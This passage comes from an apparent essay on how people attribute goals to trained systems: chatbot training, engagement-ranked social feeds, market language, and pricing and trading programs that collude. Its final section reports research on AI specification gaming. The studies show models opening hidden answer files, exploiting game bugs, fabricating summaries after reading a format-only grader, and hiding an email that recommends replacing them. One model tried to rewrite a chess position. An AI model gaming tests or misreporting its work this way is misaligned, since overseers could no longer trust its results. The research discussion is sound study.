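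*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) comes closer. 198 learners took a test before training a small language model themselves, and 222 took one afterwards. The researchers looked at how the learners' explanations of wrong or strange output changed. But a learner could explain such errors well by saying that the model had seen too little text, without considering what the training was pushing the model to do.

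The step from evolution to AI is therefore an analogy, and it fits badly in places. People who credit a designer for the wing are wrong, but people who credit engineers for the feed are partly right, because engineers did choose its objective. They are wrong only if they think the engineers also wrote the feed's behaviour.

Shtulman's contrast doesn't fully apply to training either. In the example with *w*, one number changes, with no population of competing numbers. This is closer to the transformational view, which is wrong about moths, though it would still be a mistake to think that *w* changes because it needs to. Reinforcement learning looks more like selection, since the model often generates several answers to the same problem and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

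Chi's account might predict that training is easier to understand than evolution. The training program calculates every adjustment from a single loss, so a person who looks for something in charge will find it. The word "training" could help too, because it implies that something is being taught. But it also suggests a pupil who is trying to learn, which could lead people to assume that the model had the aim from the start.

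Researchers could easily test this with a version of Shtulman's basketball question. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users more than last year's version did, though nobody at the company asked for this. Participants could choose between three explanations: a programmer must have written a rule that makes it flatter, the chatbot worked out that it needs people to like it, or users gave flattering answers higher marks and training made such answers more likely. The researchers could then ask what would happen if users began to give higher marks to blunt answers. Participants who understood the third explanation would expect the next version to be blunter, while those who had chosen it only because it sounded technical might expect the flattery to continue until someone rewrote the program.

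## What do people think recommendation algorithms are trying to do?

For more than a decade, researchers have asked people about social media feeds, which are run by trained algorithms. Knowing how these algorithms choose what to show makes it easier to judge people's answers.

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. Engagement means what a person does with a post, such as liking it, replying to it or sharing it. A model estimates how likely this viewer is to take each action. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

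score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Twitter (now X) was the first major platform to publish its recommendation formula, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). In August 2026 X published the weights it was then using, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The model predicts about sixty things for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234.

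Suppose the software has to rank two posts for one viewer. Post A is a photograph from a museum, and post B is a columnist's insult about the viewer's home town. She follows both accounts and neither follows her, so X's adjustments for strangers and mutual followers don't apply. The weights below are the published ones, but the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Chance for A | Points for A | Chance for B | Points for B |
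|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.168 | | 0.308 |

The insult ranks above the photograph, although she is four times as likely to like the photograph. The insult would rank below it only if her chance of reporting the insult were above about 0.11%, or 1 in 900. The formula uses the chance that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received, so some people were wrong to say, based on the large weight on reports, that one report cancels 468 likes.

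The sum doesn't measure whether she will be glad she saw the post, and an angry reply adds as much to it as a grateful one. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that found X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. This kind of ranking does hold people's attention, though. When Meta tried feeds closer to chronological order in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026).

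### Changing what the viewer likes

X's formula is based only on what the viewer will do with the current post. Engineers can also train a recommender to maximize its reward over weeks or months, and such a system could increase that reward by changing the viewer's tastes.

Suppose a viewer watches 60% of the gardening videos she is shown. At first she watches only 40% of videos of political arguments, but after being shown three she is hooked and watches 90%. A system that always shows the video she is most likely to watch next will show her ten gardening videos, and she will watch six on average. A system trained on total views could learn to show her ten political arguments instead, and she will watch an average of 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5. The first system might still change her tastes by accident, but it would never choose a video she is less likely to watch in order to get more views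 later.

In a 2021 simulation, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh trained a recommender on users' long-run response to political content. It learned to polarise the simulated users early on, because polarised users were easier to please later. But the researchers had written the rule for how content changed users' opinions, so the result shows what such a system would learn if people responded that way. Long-run training could also make a feed less hostile. If political rows drove people off the app within a month, a system trained on a year's viewing could learn to avoid provoking them.

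The distinction is less clear in practice because people choose the weights. A company that keeps whichever weights bring users back most often over several months could end up with a feed that changes users' tastes, even though the model only predicts the next action.

Audits of real platforms have so far shown how feeds respond to users' behaviour. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), Kaplan, Patel and colleagues created fake TikTok accounts that watched videos on one topic and skipped everything else. They then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts so they could compare different behaviour from the same starting point. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that began to skip them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested".

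Videos on a topic often came back once an account started watching them again. In all five runs with cooking videos, an account that had skipped them and then resumed watching soon got significantly more of them than one that kept skipping. But a fake account has no tastes to change, so this kind of audit can't show whether TikTok changes people's tastes.

### Knowing that the feed is filtered

In a 2015 study, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues found that 25 of 40 Facebook users didn't know that Facebook filtered their feed. When the researchers showed them the missing posts, some said they had thought their friends were hiding things from them, which means they had noticed the algorithm's effect but attributed it to their friends.

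A comparable current figure for the general public is hard to find. Felaco (2025), in *Making Sense of Algorithm*, cites a 2021 study in which many Norwegians said they had little or no awareness of algorithms, despite their country's reputation for digital skills. His own study suggests that young TikTok users know much more. He gave 50 Italians aged 18 to 26 five short stories about people using the app, such as a woman whose feed bored her at first but came to match her interests. He then asked what was going on and how to help the character. He left the word "algorithm" out of the stories to avoid giving the answer away.

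Most participants in Felaco's study recognised that an automated system was fitting the feed to the user. This result can't be compared directly with the one from 2015, because Felaco recruited people through a TikTok post, and a page of strangers' videos headed "For You" makes selection much more obvious than a page of friends' news. A few participants had no idea what was happening, and some thought people were listening through their phones' microphones.

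But only a few tried to explain what the system was for. One thought that TikTok recommends more of what people watch to keep them "entertained and engaged with the app". Many of the others were simply pleased that the app had come to understand their tastes. Most of these users were aware of the system, but there is little sign that they thought the feed had any goal beyond pleasing them.

### Where people put the goal

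In other recent studies, participants had much more definite ideas. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held seven workshops with 21 social media users who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants arranged their experiences with feeds on a board by how often each happened and how they felt about it, then designed a platform that would be better for them.

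The researchers named the folk theories they heard. In the "Theory of Corporate Intentions", companies deliberately exploit people's attention to make money. One participant said companies "know their algorithm is addictive". According to the "Theory of Engagement Abuse", they do this through an algorithm that uses every interaction to promote more engagement, whatever the effect on the user. Participants were so suspicious that reminders to take a break made them angry. One found the reminders "very patronizing because it was from the platform", although another found similar messages from video creators helpful.

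Young Americans in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), by Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, also cited money as a goal of recommendation algorithms. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them, then divided ten coins among similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones but didn't engage with them any more. The researchers analyzed only the 20 people who showed this gap, leaving out four who didn't.

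In interviews, 20 people said that controversy attracts engagement and that engagement earns platforms money. The interviewers had just shown them a feed sorted by engagement, which may have suggested the answer. When the researchers asked them to design a feed for an imaginary user, two of the 20 did so with the company's interests in mind. One reasoned that a company's goal would be to keep people on the site "as long as possible". But people who were most satisfied with their own feeds credited themselves. One wrote, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content."

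People who are struggling with a feed may talk about the algorithm. For *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (2025), Vera and Ghosh interviewed 14 current or former TikTok users about videos they couldn't get rid of. One had seen videos about antibiotics ever since a friend borrowed his phone to search for a health problem. Another suspected that she had once left a video playing on a loop, "so it assumes I'm interested". Nine of the 14 tried to correct such mistakes by scrolling away quickly.

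These users took something close to Dennett's intentional stance, since they predicted what the feed would do by asking what it believed about them. But we can't tell from their words whether they saw it as an agent. The user who said "it assumes" also complained that "they" had over-emphasised one search, and people say that a satnav "thinks" they are on another road without believing it has a mind.

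Some people see the algorithm as more like a companion. For *Becoming Intimate with Algorithms* (2026), Strecker interviewed 20 TikTok users in Brazil who tried to "train" their feeds. Some felt they were "sharing a secret with the algorithm" when it learned about their embarrassing tastes. Strecker interprets using TikTok as essentially a relationship with its algorithm, though only some of the users described anything intimate. Kang and Lou had already found the habit of training outside Brazil, in interviews with 25 TikTok users for *AI agency vs. human agency* (2022).

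These studies can be sorted roughly by where people put the goal, though many people gave more than one answer.

| Where people put the goal | Who put it there | How they dealt with unwanted posts |
|---|---|---|
| In the company | Most people in the studies by Milton and colleagues and Kim and colleagues | Often distrusted the platform's own tools |
| In the algorithm | Many of the users Vera and Ghosh interviewed | Tried to correct its mistaken ideas about them |
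| In themselves | Users who train their feeds, in the studies by Strecker and Kang and Lou | Gave it better examples by liking and searching |
| Nowhere in particular | Many of the users in Felaco's study | Scrolled on and waited for something better |

None of these samples represents the public. The workshop participants had agreed to discuss social media and their mental health, and Vera and Ghosh chose people who had complaints. Such groups were likely to have strong views about feeds.

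### Predicting the order of two posts

People might correctly identify what is responsible for their feed and still be unable to predict what it will do next. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They created 25 ways of ranking political posts from X and assigned each of 1,250 people to one. Participants studied a ranked feed, practised with feedback and then guessed which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

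The researchers thought that people would succeed only if the algorithm's rule came to mind easily, formed a single idea, and matched people's own judgement of the same thing. Participants were right 85% of the time when a rule met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it didn't, which is barely better than chance.

The algorithm's complexity mattered much less. People did well with a large neural network that ranked posts by toxicity, because they could recognise toxicity themselves. They did badly with a simple rule that ranked posts by the share of their punctuation that was commas, which hardly anyone thought of. Some people predicted well despite misunderstanding the algorithm. Those who thought a feed counted likes, replies and views could do well even if it counted only likes, because popular posts tend to have plenty of all three.

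Popowski and colleagues expect engagement to be a difficult case because many people can grasp it as one idea but can't weigh its parts the way the formula does. Participants were close to guessing even when a formula used just three visible numbers (likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views). X's formula uses about sixty predictions, many of them about things no viewer can see. Unlike ordinary viewers, participants also saw the lowest-ranked posts and knew there was a rule to find. Every participant with the same algorithm faced the same rule, whereas a real feed adapts to each viewer.

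So a viewer who knows that a feed ranks by engagement might guess that the insult will rank above the museum photograph, but she would be unlikely to guess that a 1 in 900 chance of a report would reverse the order.

### Is the company the right answer?

People who say the company set the algorithm's goal are right. In 2023, going by the figures in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, Twitter gave a predicted reply 54 times the weight of a predicted like. By August 2026, X had cut that to ten times. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in December. The company chooses these numbers, not the ranking model, so a person who wants a different feed has reason to complain to the company.

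Naming the company also gives people a quick way to predict what the algorithm will do. Workshop participants expected any interaction with a post to bring more posts like it, and they were right about the direction of the effect even though they knew nothing about the algorithm's weights. Some hesitated to correct harmful posts about mental illness in case commenting filled their feeds with more of them.

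People are mistaken when they imagine that the company intends each result. Some workshop participants believed that platforms meant to harm their well-being. X's published formula has no term for making anyone miserable, and a user's distress raises a post's score only if it makes her more likely to reply, share or keep looking. A user who thinks the company wants her attention, and expects sad videos only if she lingers on them, is more likely to be right than one who thinks it wants to upset her and expects them whatever she does.

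People who distrust the company may also overlook controls that work. Almost everyone in the workshops said that buttons for rejecting content didn't work, as one would expect if a platform cared only about engagement. But in Kaplan and colleagues' test, the "Not Interested" button cut cooking videos by 84%. The two findings may be compatible, because the fake accounts in the test pressed the button on every cooking video they saw, and few people are so thorough. TikTok also puts the button in a menu where many users may never find it. Still, a person who thinks the button is a sham is unlikely to press it often enough to see an effect.

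Knowing what a feed is for doesn't reliably change how people use it. One of Felaco's participants knew she could steer her recommendations but didn't bother, "maybe out of laziness". Most people in the workshops used at least one of these platforms every day, even though they thought the companies were exploiting them. This is some evidence against Crook's view that recognition makes people careful, but it doesn't refute it, because people can think a company is exploiting them without seeing its feed as an agent. Milton and colleagues also point out that social media is the best source of support some people with mental illness have, so they may have good reasons to stay.

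Effort is another obstacle. El Malki and colleagues let 15 users of the social network Bluesky build their own feeds by describing what they wanted in plain language. The users felt more in control, but building the feeds took more work than they were used to.

Studies of current users probably underestimate how often knowledge changes behaviour, because people who have quit an app rarely volunteer to discuss it. Vera and Ghosh did include one former user. She kept getting videos of women who got up at five, drank green juice and exercised for an hour, and she deleted her account when she couldn't get rid of them.

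## Do people see purpose in markets, companies and trading programs?

TikTok users who think the company wants their attention are attributing a goal to something that has no face or body. People also talk as though stock markets want things. If they mean it literally, the lack of a body can't be enough to stop people from seeing a goal in something.

### When the Nasdaq climbs

*Metaphors and the market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) examined how people describe the daily movements of stock indices such as the Nasdaq, which then covered more than 4,000 shares. It distinguished agent metaphors, which describe a movement as the index's own action ("the Nasdaq climbed higher"), from object metaphors, which describe it as something that happened to the index ("the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff"). The researchers chose indices because a remark about Apple's shares could be about Apple's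 staff, while a remark about an index could not plausibly refer to a joint decision by the employees of thousands of companies.

Researchers collected 1,454 descriptions of market movements from an evening programme on CNBC, an American business channel, in the first half of 2000. They counted 569 agent metaphors, which describe prices as acting deliberately, and 433 object metaphors, which describe prices as inanimate things being moved. The more an index had gained that day, the larger the share of agent metaphors (a correlation of 0.27) and the smaller the share of object metaphors (−0.33). This pattern was clearest on days without wide price swings. In 774 later descriptions, price direction had the same effect, but how steady the price was reliably affected only the object metaphors.

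Students who described price charts in a laboratory showed both effects, using the most action-like language for steady rises and the least for steady falls. The result was the same whether the researchers presented a rise as good news about jobs or bad news about energy shortages, so wishful thinking doesn't explain it. Morris and colleagues suggest that people associate upward movement with living things because animals can climb, while objects like rocks only fall.

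If this also applies to other graphs, people are less likely to notice training, because the line on a training graph falls steadily, which is the shape that least suggests an agent.

Another experiment tested whether the wording changes forecasts. Students at Cornell University saw a day's prices with a short commentary and predicted the next day's closing price on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no change. The table shows how much higher their predictions were after a rising day than after a falling one.

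| Commentary | Prices in a chart | Prices in a table |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphors | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphors | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphors | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Agent metaphors made people more likely to expect a market trend to continue. This is a mistake if daily movements follow a random walk, as Morris and colleagues assume, because today's direction then doesn't help predict tomorrow's.

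The wording had a clear effect with charts but not with tables of numbers. Perhaps the line on a chart gives the index something like a body, a single object that moves through space, as in the experiments with triangles and balls. But the difference between charts and tables was not statistically significant for people's own forecasts. Agent metaphors also made people think that the commentator expected the trend to continue, and this accounted for the change in what they expected themselves. They may have taken "climbed" as a tip from an expert without imagining a climber. (The paper also reports 64 participants, while its statistics imply 108.)

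Caruso, Waytz and Epley (2010), in *The intentional mind and the hot hand*, claimed more generally that people expect a streak to continue when they perceive an intention behind it. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, give reasons to doubt that intention explains this expectation. They showed 144 people sequences that ended in streaks and asked how likely each streak was to continue. Some people thought the results came from an investment analyst's portfolio, some from a company's share price and some from a bingo machine. Longer streaks raised expectations in all three groups, and forecasts for the share price did not differ significantly from those for the analyst's portfolio.

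Rao and Hastie then told 156 other people that each outcome came up exactly half the time. These people still expected long streaks to continue for the analyst and the share price, but not for the bingo machine. They may think that the odds can change for an analyst or a company but not for a bingo machine, rather than treating a share price like a person. If so, a person can expect a share price to keep rising without seeing any agent in it.

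### What a company wants

Companies are a better test, because people do say that a company plans or wants something. In *Intuitions about consciousness*, Knobe and Prinz (2008) found that people are more willing to attribute intentions than feelings to groups. Most of us can say that a firm intends to open a shop in Leeds, but it sounds odd to say that the firm has a headache. According to the paper, whether people attribute feelings to something depends especially on its physical make-up.

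People attribute plans to companies even though companies have no bodies, but the missing body may prevent people from attributing pain or joy to them. Sytsma and Machery object that companies also differ from individuals in organisation and behaviour, so the missing body may not explain the reluctance about feelings. Their objection doesn't affect the finding that people attribute intentions to companies, which is enough to refute any simple rule that people overlook goals in things without bodies.

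Still, unlike a feed, a company has offices, a chief executive who says "we want" in interviews, and employees with faces. Psychologists asked 24 people to rate 20 groups, including McDonald's, the New York Yankees and all Facebook users. The more tightly knit a group seemed, the more of a mind people thought it had (a correlation of 0.87).

The psychologists then described student clubs to 62 people in different ways. In one version, the members of the drama club were all seniors from the same town who shared a house. In another, they came from around the world and had acted in different productions. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated close-knit clubs 4.5 on average for having a mind and loosely connected clubs 3.2. They rated the average member's mind 5.4 in the close-knit clubs and 6.1 in the loosely connected ones. The same trade-off between the group's mind and its members' minds appeared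 when 25 people watched cartoon fish that either swam in coordination or didn't.

When people saw more mind in a group, they saw less in its members, so they were not just attributing the members' minds to the group. They seem to respond to many individuals acting as one. People can see this in a shoal of fish or read about it in a description of a club, but someone using a feed can see neither its parts nor how they work together.

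It is only a guess that having a name or a spokesperson helps people see a company as an agent, because every group in these experiments had a name and none of the experiments compared groups with and without a spokesperson. People who talk about what a company wants may also be using shorthand, since other research suggests that many people who attribute an intention to a group are thinking of its members.

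### Two programs and a price

Pricing programs have no members to think of, and they can produce an outcome that nobody chose. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two programs compete as sellers in a simulated market, each with the objective of increasing its own long-run profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

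In every round, each program chose one of 15 prices. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more that round by changing its own price, was about 1.47. The price that would maximise their joint profit, as if they were a single monopoly, was about 1.92. Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous round, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every situation and every price it might charge, it stored an estimate of the long-run profit, or 3,375 estimates in all. After each round it updated one of them:

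new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation)

Suppose the old estimate is 5, the program earns 0.30 this round, and its highest estimate in the new situation is 5.20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04, so the program becomes slightly more likely to choose that price in that situation again. This method is called Q-learning. The programs first chose prices at random, then gradually relied more on their estimates.

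The pricing programs settled on high prices after hundreds of thousands of rounds or more. On a scale where 0% is competitive profit and 100% is monopoly profit, profits averaged 85% with two programs, 64% with three and 56% with four. When two programs gave much less weight to future profits, the figure fell to 16%.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds, and the program forced to cut first earned 3 to 4% less profit on average. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how economists think real cartels keep prices high.

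Prices that return to the same level after a disturbance look like equifinality, but a marble also returns to the bottom of a bowl. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs of programs to see which comparison fits better. They found the same high prices and the same recovery after a cut. They also found three things that a cartel wouldn't lead one to expect:

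- When they forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut.
- A one-round price cut usually lost money, but the best possible departure from the usual pattern would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. The programs hadn't found it.
- Trained programs that met new partners, with learning switched off, priced only 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, compared with 67% with their old partners.

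Calvano and colleagues had a reply to the marble comparison. After a small price cut, both programs cut their prices further before recovering, which is odd if prices are only sliding back to a resting point. But the programs also started a price war when a rival charged *more*, and it is hard to see why a cartel would do that. The high prices are well established, but it is doubtful that the programs were following a plan to keep them high. An observer who saw a conspiracy would probably be attributing too much agency to them, although she would be right that customers were paying too much.

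It is also unclear how much this shows about real shops. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes research in which programs that also calculate what they would have earned at other prices tend to end up charging competitive prices. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts that profit margins rose where two neighbouring stations both adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. This is what one would expect if the programs' reactions to each other raised prices, though margins can't show what the programs had learned.

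### Traders that hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a financial market in which speculators know something about what an asset is worth. A speculator who trades heavily moves the price and reveals what she knows. Speculators earn more if they all trade less, but each is tempted to trade a little more than the others. When learning programs replaced the speculators, the programs traded less and made more than competitive profits "without agreement, communication, or intent".

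Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. When there is little random trading and many investors pay no attention to information, the programs learn to treat an unusual price as a sign that another program has traded too much, and respond by trading heavily themselves. In other conditions, the cause is a bias in learning: a program that loses money on a bold trade through bad luck rarely tries it again, even if the trade would be profitable on average. Profits then stay high because all the programs have learned to be too cautious, without any of them threatening another.

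Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counts 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the Wharton paper and asks, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" He has a point about the word, especially where the behavior results from bad luck. But his objection doesn't affect the finding that other traders do worse than they would in a competitive market.

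### No agreement to find

The choice of word matters in law because antitrust law generally prohibits agreements between competitors to keep prices high, not the high prices themselves. *Learning to Charge More* explains that programs that reach high prices without communicating are therefore generally lawful, and that American cases about pricing algorithms have so far fitted the usual pattern of an agreement. In 2024, for example, the Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords had agreed to share private data with its rent-setting software. A California law in force since January 2026 also targets pricing software that competitors share. Neither the claim against RealPage nor the California law would obviously apply to two shops whose separate programs had simply learned from each other's prices.

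The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed that the law look for strategies that punish price cuts, rather than for an agreement. Work by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso makes this harder, because the standard test for punishment can give a positive result when nothing is being enforced. Such a test can also miss high prices that arise without punishment. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a broader test that would let regulators identify sellers whose programs either make statistical mistakes or learn to collude. This would avoid the question of intent, but a seller could face legal trouble for using a bad program.

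### Plotters and processes

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways of explaining a pattern. An invisible-hand explanation shows how something that looks planned arose without a plan. A hidden-hand explanation traces apparently unconnected events to somebody's design. A driver who notices that both petrol stations in her town have raised their prices could suppose that the owners made a deal, or that two programs each set prices to increase their own station's profit and both prices rose as a result.

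There is some evidence that people prefer to explain economic events by what individuals did. When David Leiser and colleagues asked people in several countries about the 2008 financial crisis, respondents tended to blame the moral and intellectual failings of individuals rather than the workings of a complex system. Pascal Boyer and Michael Bang Petersen have argued that people understand whole economies through intuitions suited to exchanges between individuals, such as wariness of cheats. This isn't evidence that people generally prefer conspiracies to unplanned processes as explanations, because people can blame greedy bankers without believing that they plotted together.

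A driver who suspects the owners of making a deal has noticed that the price is too high, but she is wrong about what would lower it. She will expect it to fall if a regulator stops the owners from talking to each other. If they never talked, the price will stay where it is until someone changes the programs.

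## Is an AI that exploits a flaw in its task malfunctioning or pursuing a goal?

The pricing programs earned more money, as their owners wanted, but other AI systems score well in ways nobody wanted. A programmer who asks for code that passes a set of tests may get code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a task in a way its designers did not intend. An onlooker could see it as a fault, like a vending machine dropping two drinks, or as a system pursuing a high score and finding an easy way to get one.

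The term "reward hacking" can refer to two things that happen at different times. In the narrow sense, it happens during training, which can strengthen behaviour that exploits a flaw in the scoring. After training, a model may cheat on a task that somebody gives it in words, even though the score no longer changes the model. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some researchers call both reward hacking.

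Reward hacking in training can lead to cheating later, but either can occur without the other. A model trained on perfectly accurate rewards might learn never to give up, and then cheat when it meets a task it can't do. A flawed reward might instead teach a model to flatter people, which isn't cheating on a task.

### The boat that never finished

The best-known example is about a decade old. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course (OpenAI, 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*).

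Everything the boat did can be described as either a bug or a strategy. In the first description, the scoring rule rewarded the wrong thing, and training reinforced some steering movements that happened to score points. In the second, the agent was seeking points and had found a good place to get them.

The two explanations predict different behavior once someone fixes the flaw. Suppose the programmers stop the targets from reappearing but leave the trained agent unchanged. If the agent has only a habit, the boat will keep circling an empty patch of water. If it is pursuing points, it will look for them elsewhere, and may finish the race if finishing earns points.

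The programmers must check for a new trick before they retrain the agent. Retraining would produce some other high-scoring behaviour whether the agent had been malfunctioning or pursuing a goal, so a new trick would no longer be evidence of either.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised researchers. In one, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game "to feign success". The word "feign" implies that the agent had a strategy, but the behavior could also be described as a flaw in how success was measured, since hallucinations counted as the real thing. If the developers fixed the measurement, an agent acting from habit would keep taking the drug, while an agent pursuing a high score would stop and try something else.

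People can also make the opposite mistake and take a move that serves a goal for an error. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo placed a stone where players learn from childhood not to put one. Go players knew the program was trying to win, but David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls that they thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move was one of AlphaGo's best and helped it win the game.

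### Evidence of a goal

Researchers rarely get to repair a flaw and watch what the same agent does next, so they also use other evidence, none of which is conclusive.

| Test | Prediction if it is a fault | Prediction if it is a strategy | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system exploit the flaw repeatedly? | Only when the same trigger occurs | Whenever it helps | Broken machines repeat themselves too |
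| Does it find a new route after a fix? | No | Yes | With enough attempts, one may succeed by luck |
| Does it state that it is breaking the rules? | No | Often | What a model writes may not be what drives its behaviour |
| Does it respond to incentives? | No | It cheats more when it has more to gain | A model may take the incentive as an instruction |

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted ways to cheat in text games and used software to flag each time a model used one (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*). In Wordle, for example, the model had to guess a hidden word, but it could also browse a few files, one of which contained the answer. Other games had an exploitable bug in their code. In some two-player games, one file showed the opponent's instructions and another let the model add to what the opponent read.

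Researchers tested 12 models on 21 games, with five runs of three games each. The average cheating rate was 17.2%, with a range from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited the bug in 34.8% of runs, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% and opened the answer file in 12.7%. The software counted opening the file as cheating even if a model was only looking around. Interfering with what the opponent reads is harder to do by accident, and models did it in only 3.8% of runs.

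In one test, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with access to their earlier games. They often took several games to find the answer file, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. The repeated cheating is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the model had a goal, because the model may have been copying what it did in earlier games.

Most models cheated more as the games got harder, which is consistent with cheating in order to win. But a model that has run out of legitimate strategies might also open more files without any plan.

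To test incentives, Roth and colleagues told some models only to win, others that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, and a third group that they would be replaced if they failed. Higher stakes made little difference, except that the Claude and Gemini models cheated less. This is evidence against the idea that pressure makes models cheat. It is weaker evidence about whether they have goals, since every model had been told to win and a threat in a prompt may not change what the model pursues. Rules had a clearer effect. All five models in this experiment cheated less when told to follow the rules, and even less when told explicitly not to hack, but cheating never disappeared.

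### The angry customer

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, two of which test whether a model's behavior changes with its incentives. In one, a model works in customer service and has to end each chat with a link where the customer can rate it. Some customers are friendly and others are belligerent. A model that is after good ratings should leave out the link more often for the belligerent ones. In the other, a model sorts a user's emails, including one in which a colleague recommends replacing either the user's email assistant, which is the model itself, or an assistant for a different app. The researchers checked whether the model hid the email more often when it recommended replacing the email assistant.

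These comparisons are good because the tempting action stays the same and only the benefit changes, but they aren't perfect. A model might forget the link because an angry chat ended badly, not because of ratings. The researchers also counted negative differences as zero, so chance alone could make a model seem slightly influenced by the benefit.

The researchers also tested the effect of thinking time. More reasoning should give a model a chance to correct its cheating if the cheating is a slip, but help it cheat if the cheating is deliberate. All six models cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three the margins of error overlapped. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning, which doesn't fit either account neatly.

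The researchers' strongest result comes from comparing four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for solving problems by reasoning. This training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding tasks, which such training often uses, and 43% in other tasks. Some of the rise may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

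In another setting, a model had to summarise articles, one of which was missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't do, the rate of made-up summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Many of these models therefore made up summaries only when they hadn't been told they could skip one, so they were probably not determined to deceive.

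### The chimpanzee who wanted an orange

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against reading intentions into AI systems too quickly. They are writing about scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the system's makers don't want. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers thought she had invented a phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his most famous "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to demand an orange repeatedly. Nim seemed to have learned that signing frantically brought treats sooner, which is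 rather like reward hacking.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses words like "pretending" without justification. For example, one study of models playing chess against a strong program counted an unexpected move as a possible hack because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have been playing badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 model did try to hack the game, since it attempted to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

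Summerfield and colleagues also suggest a control condition. If a model sometimes stays on when given contradictory instructions about shutting itself down, researchers should check whether it is just as inconsistent when given contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to choose. The same cause could explain both results, even though only the first sounds like a threat to humanity. They want better evidence of scheming because they take the risk seriously.

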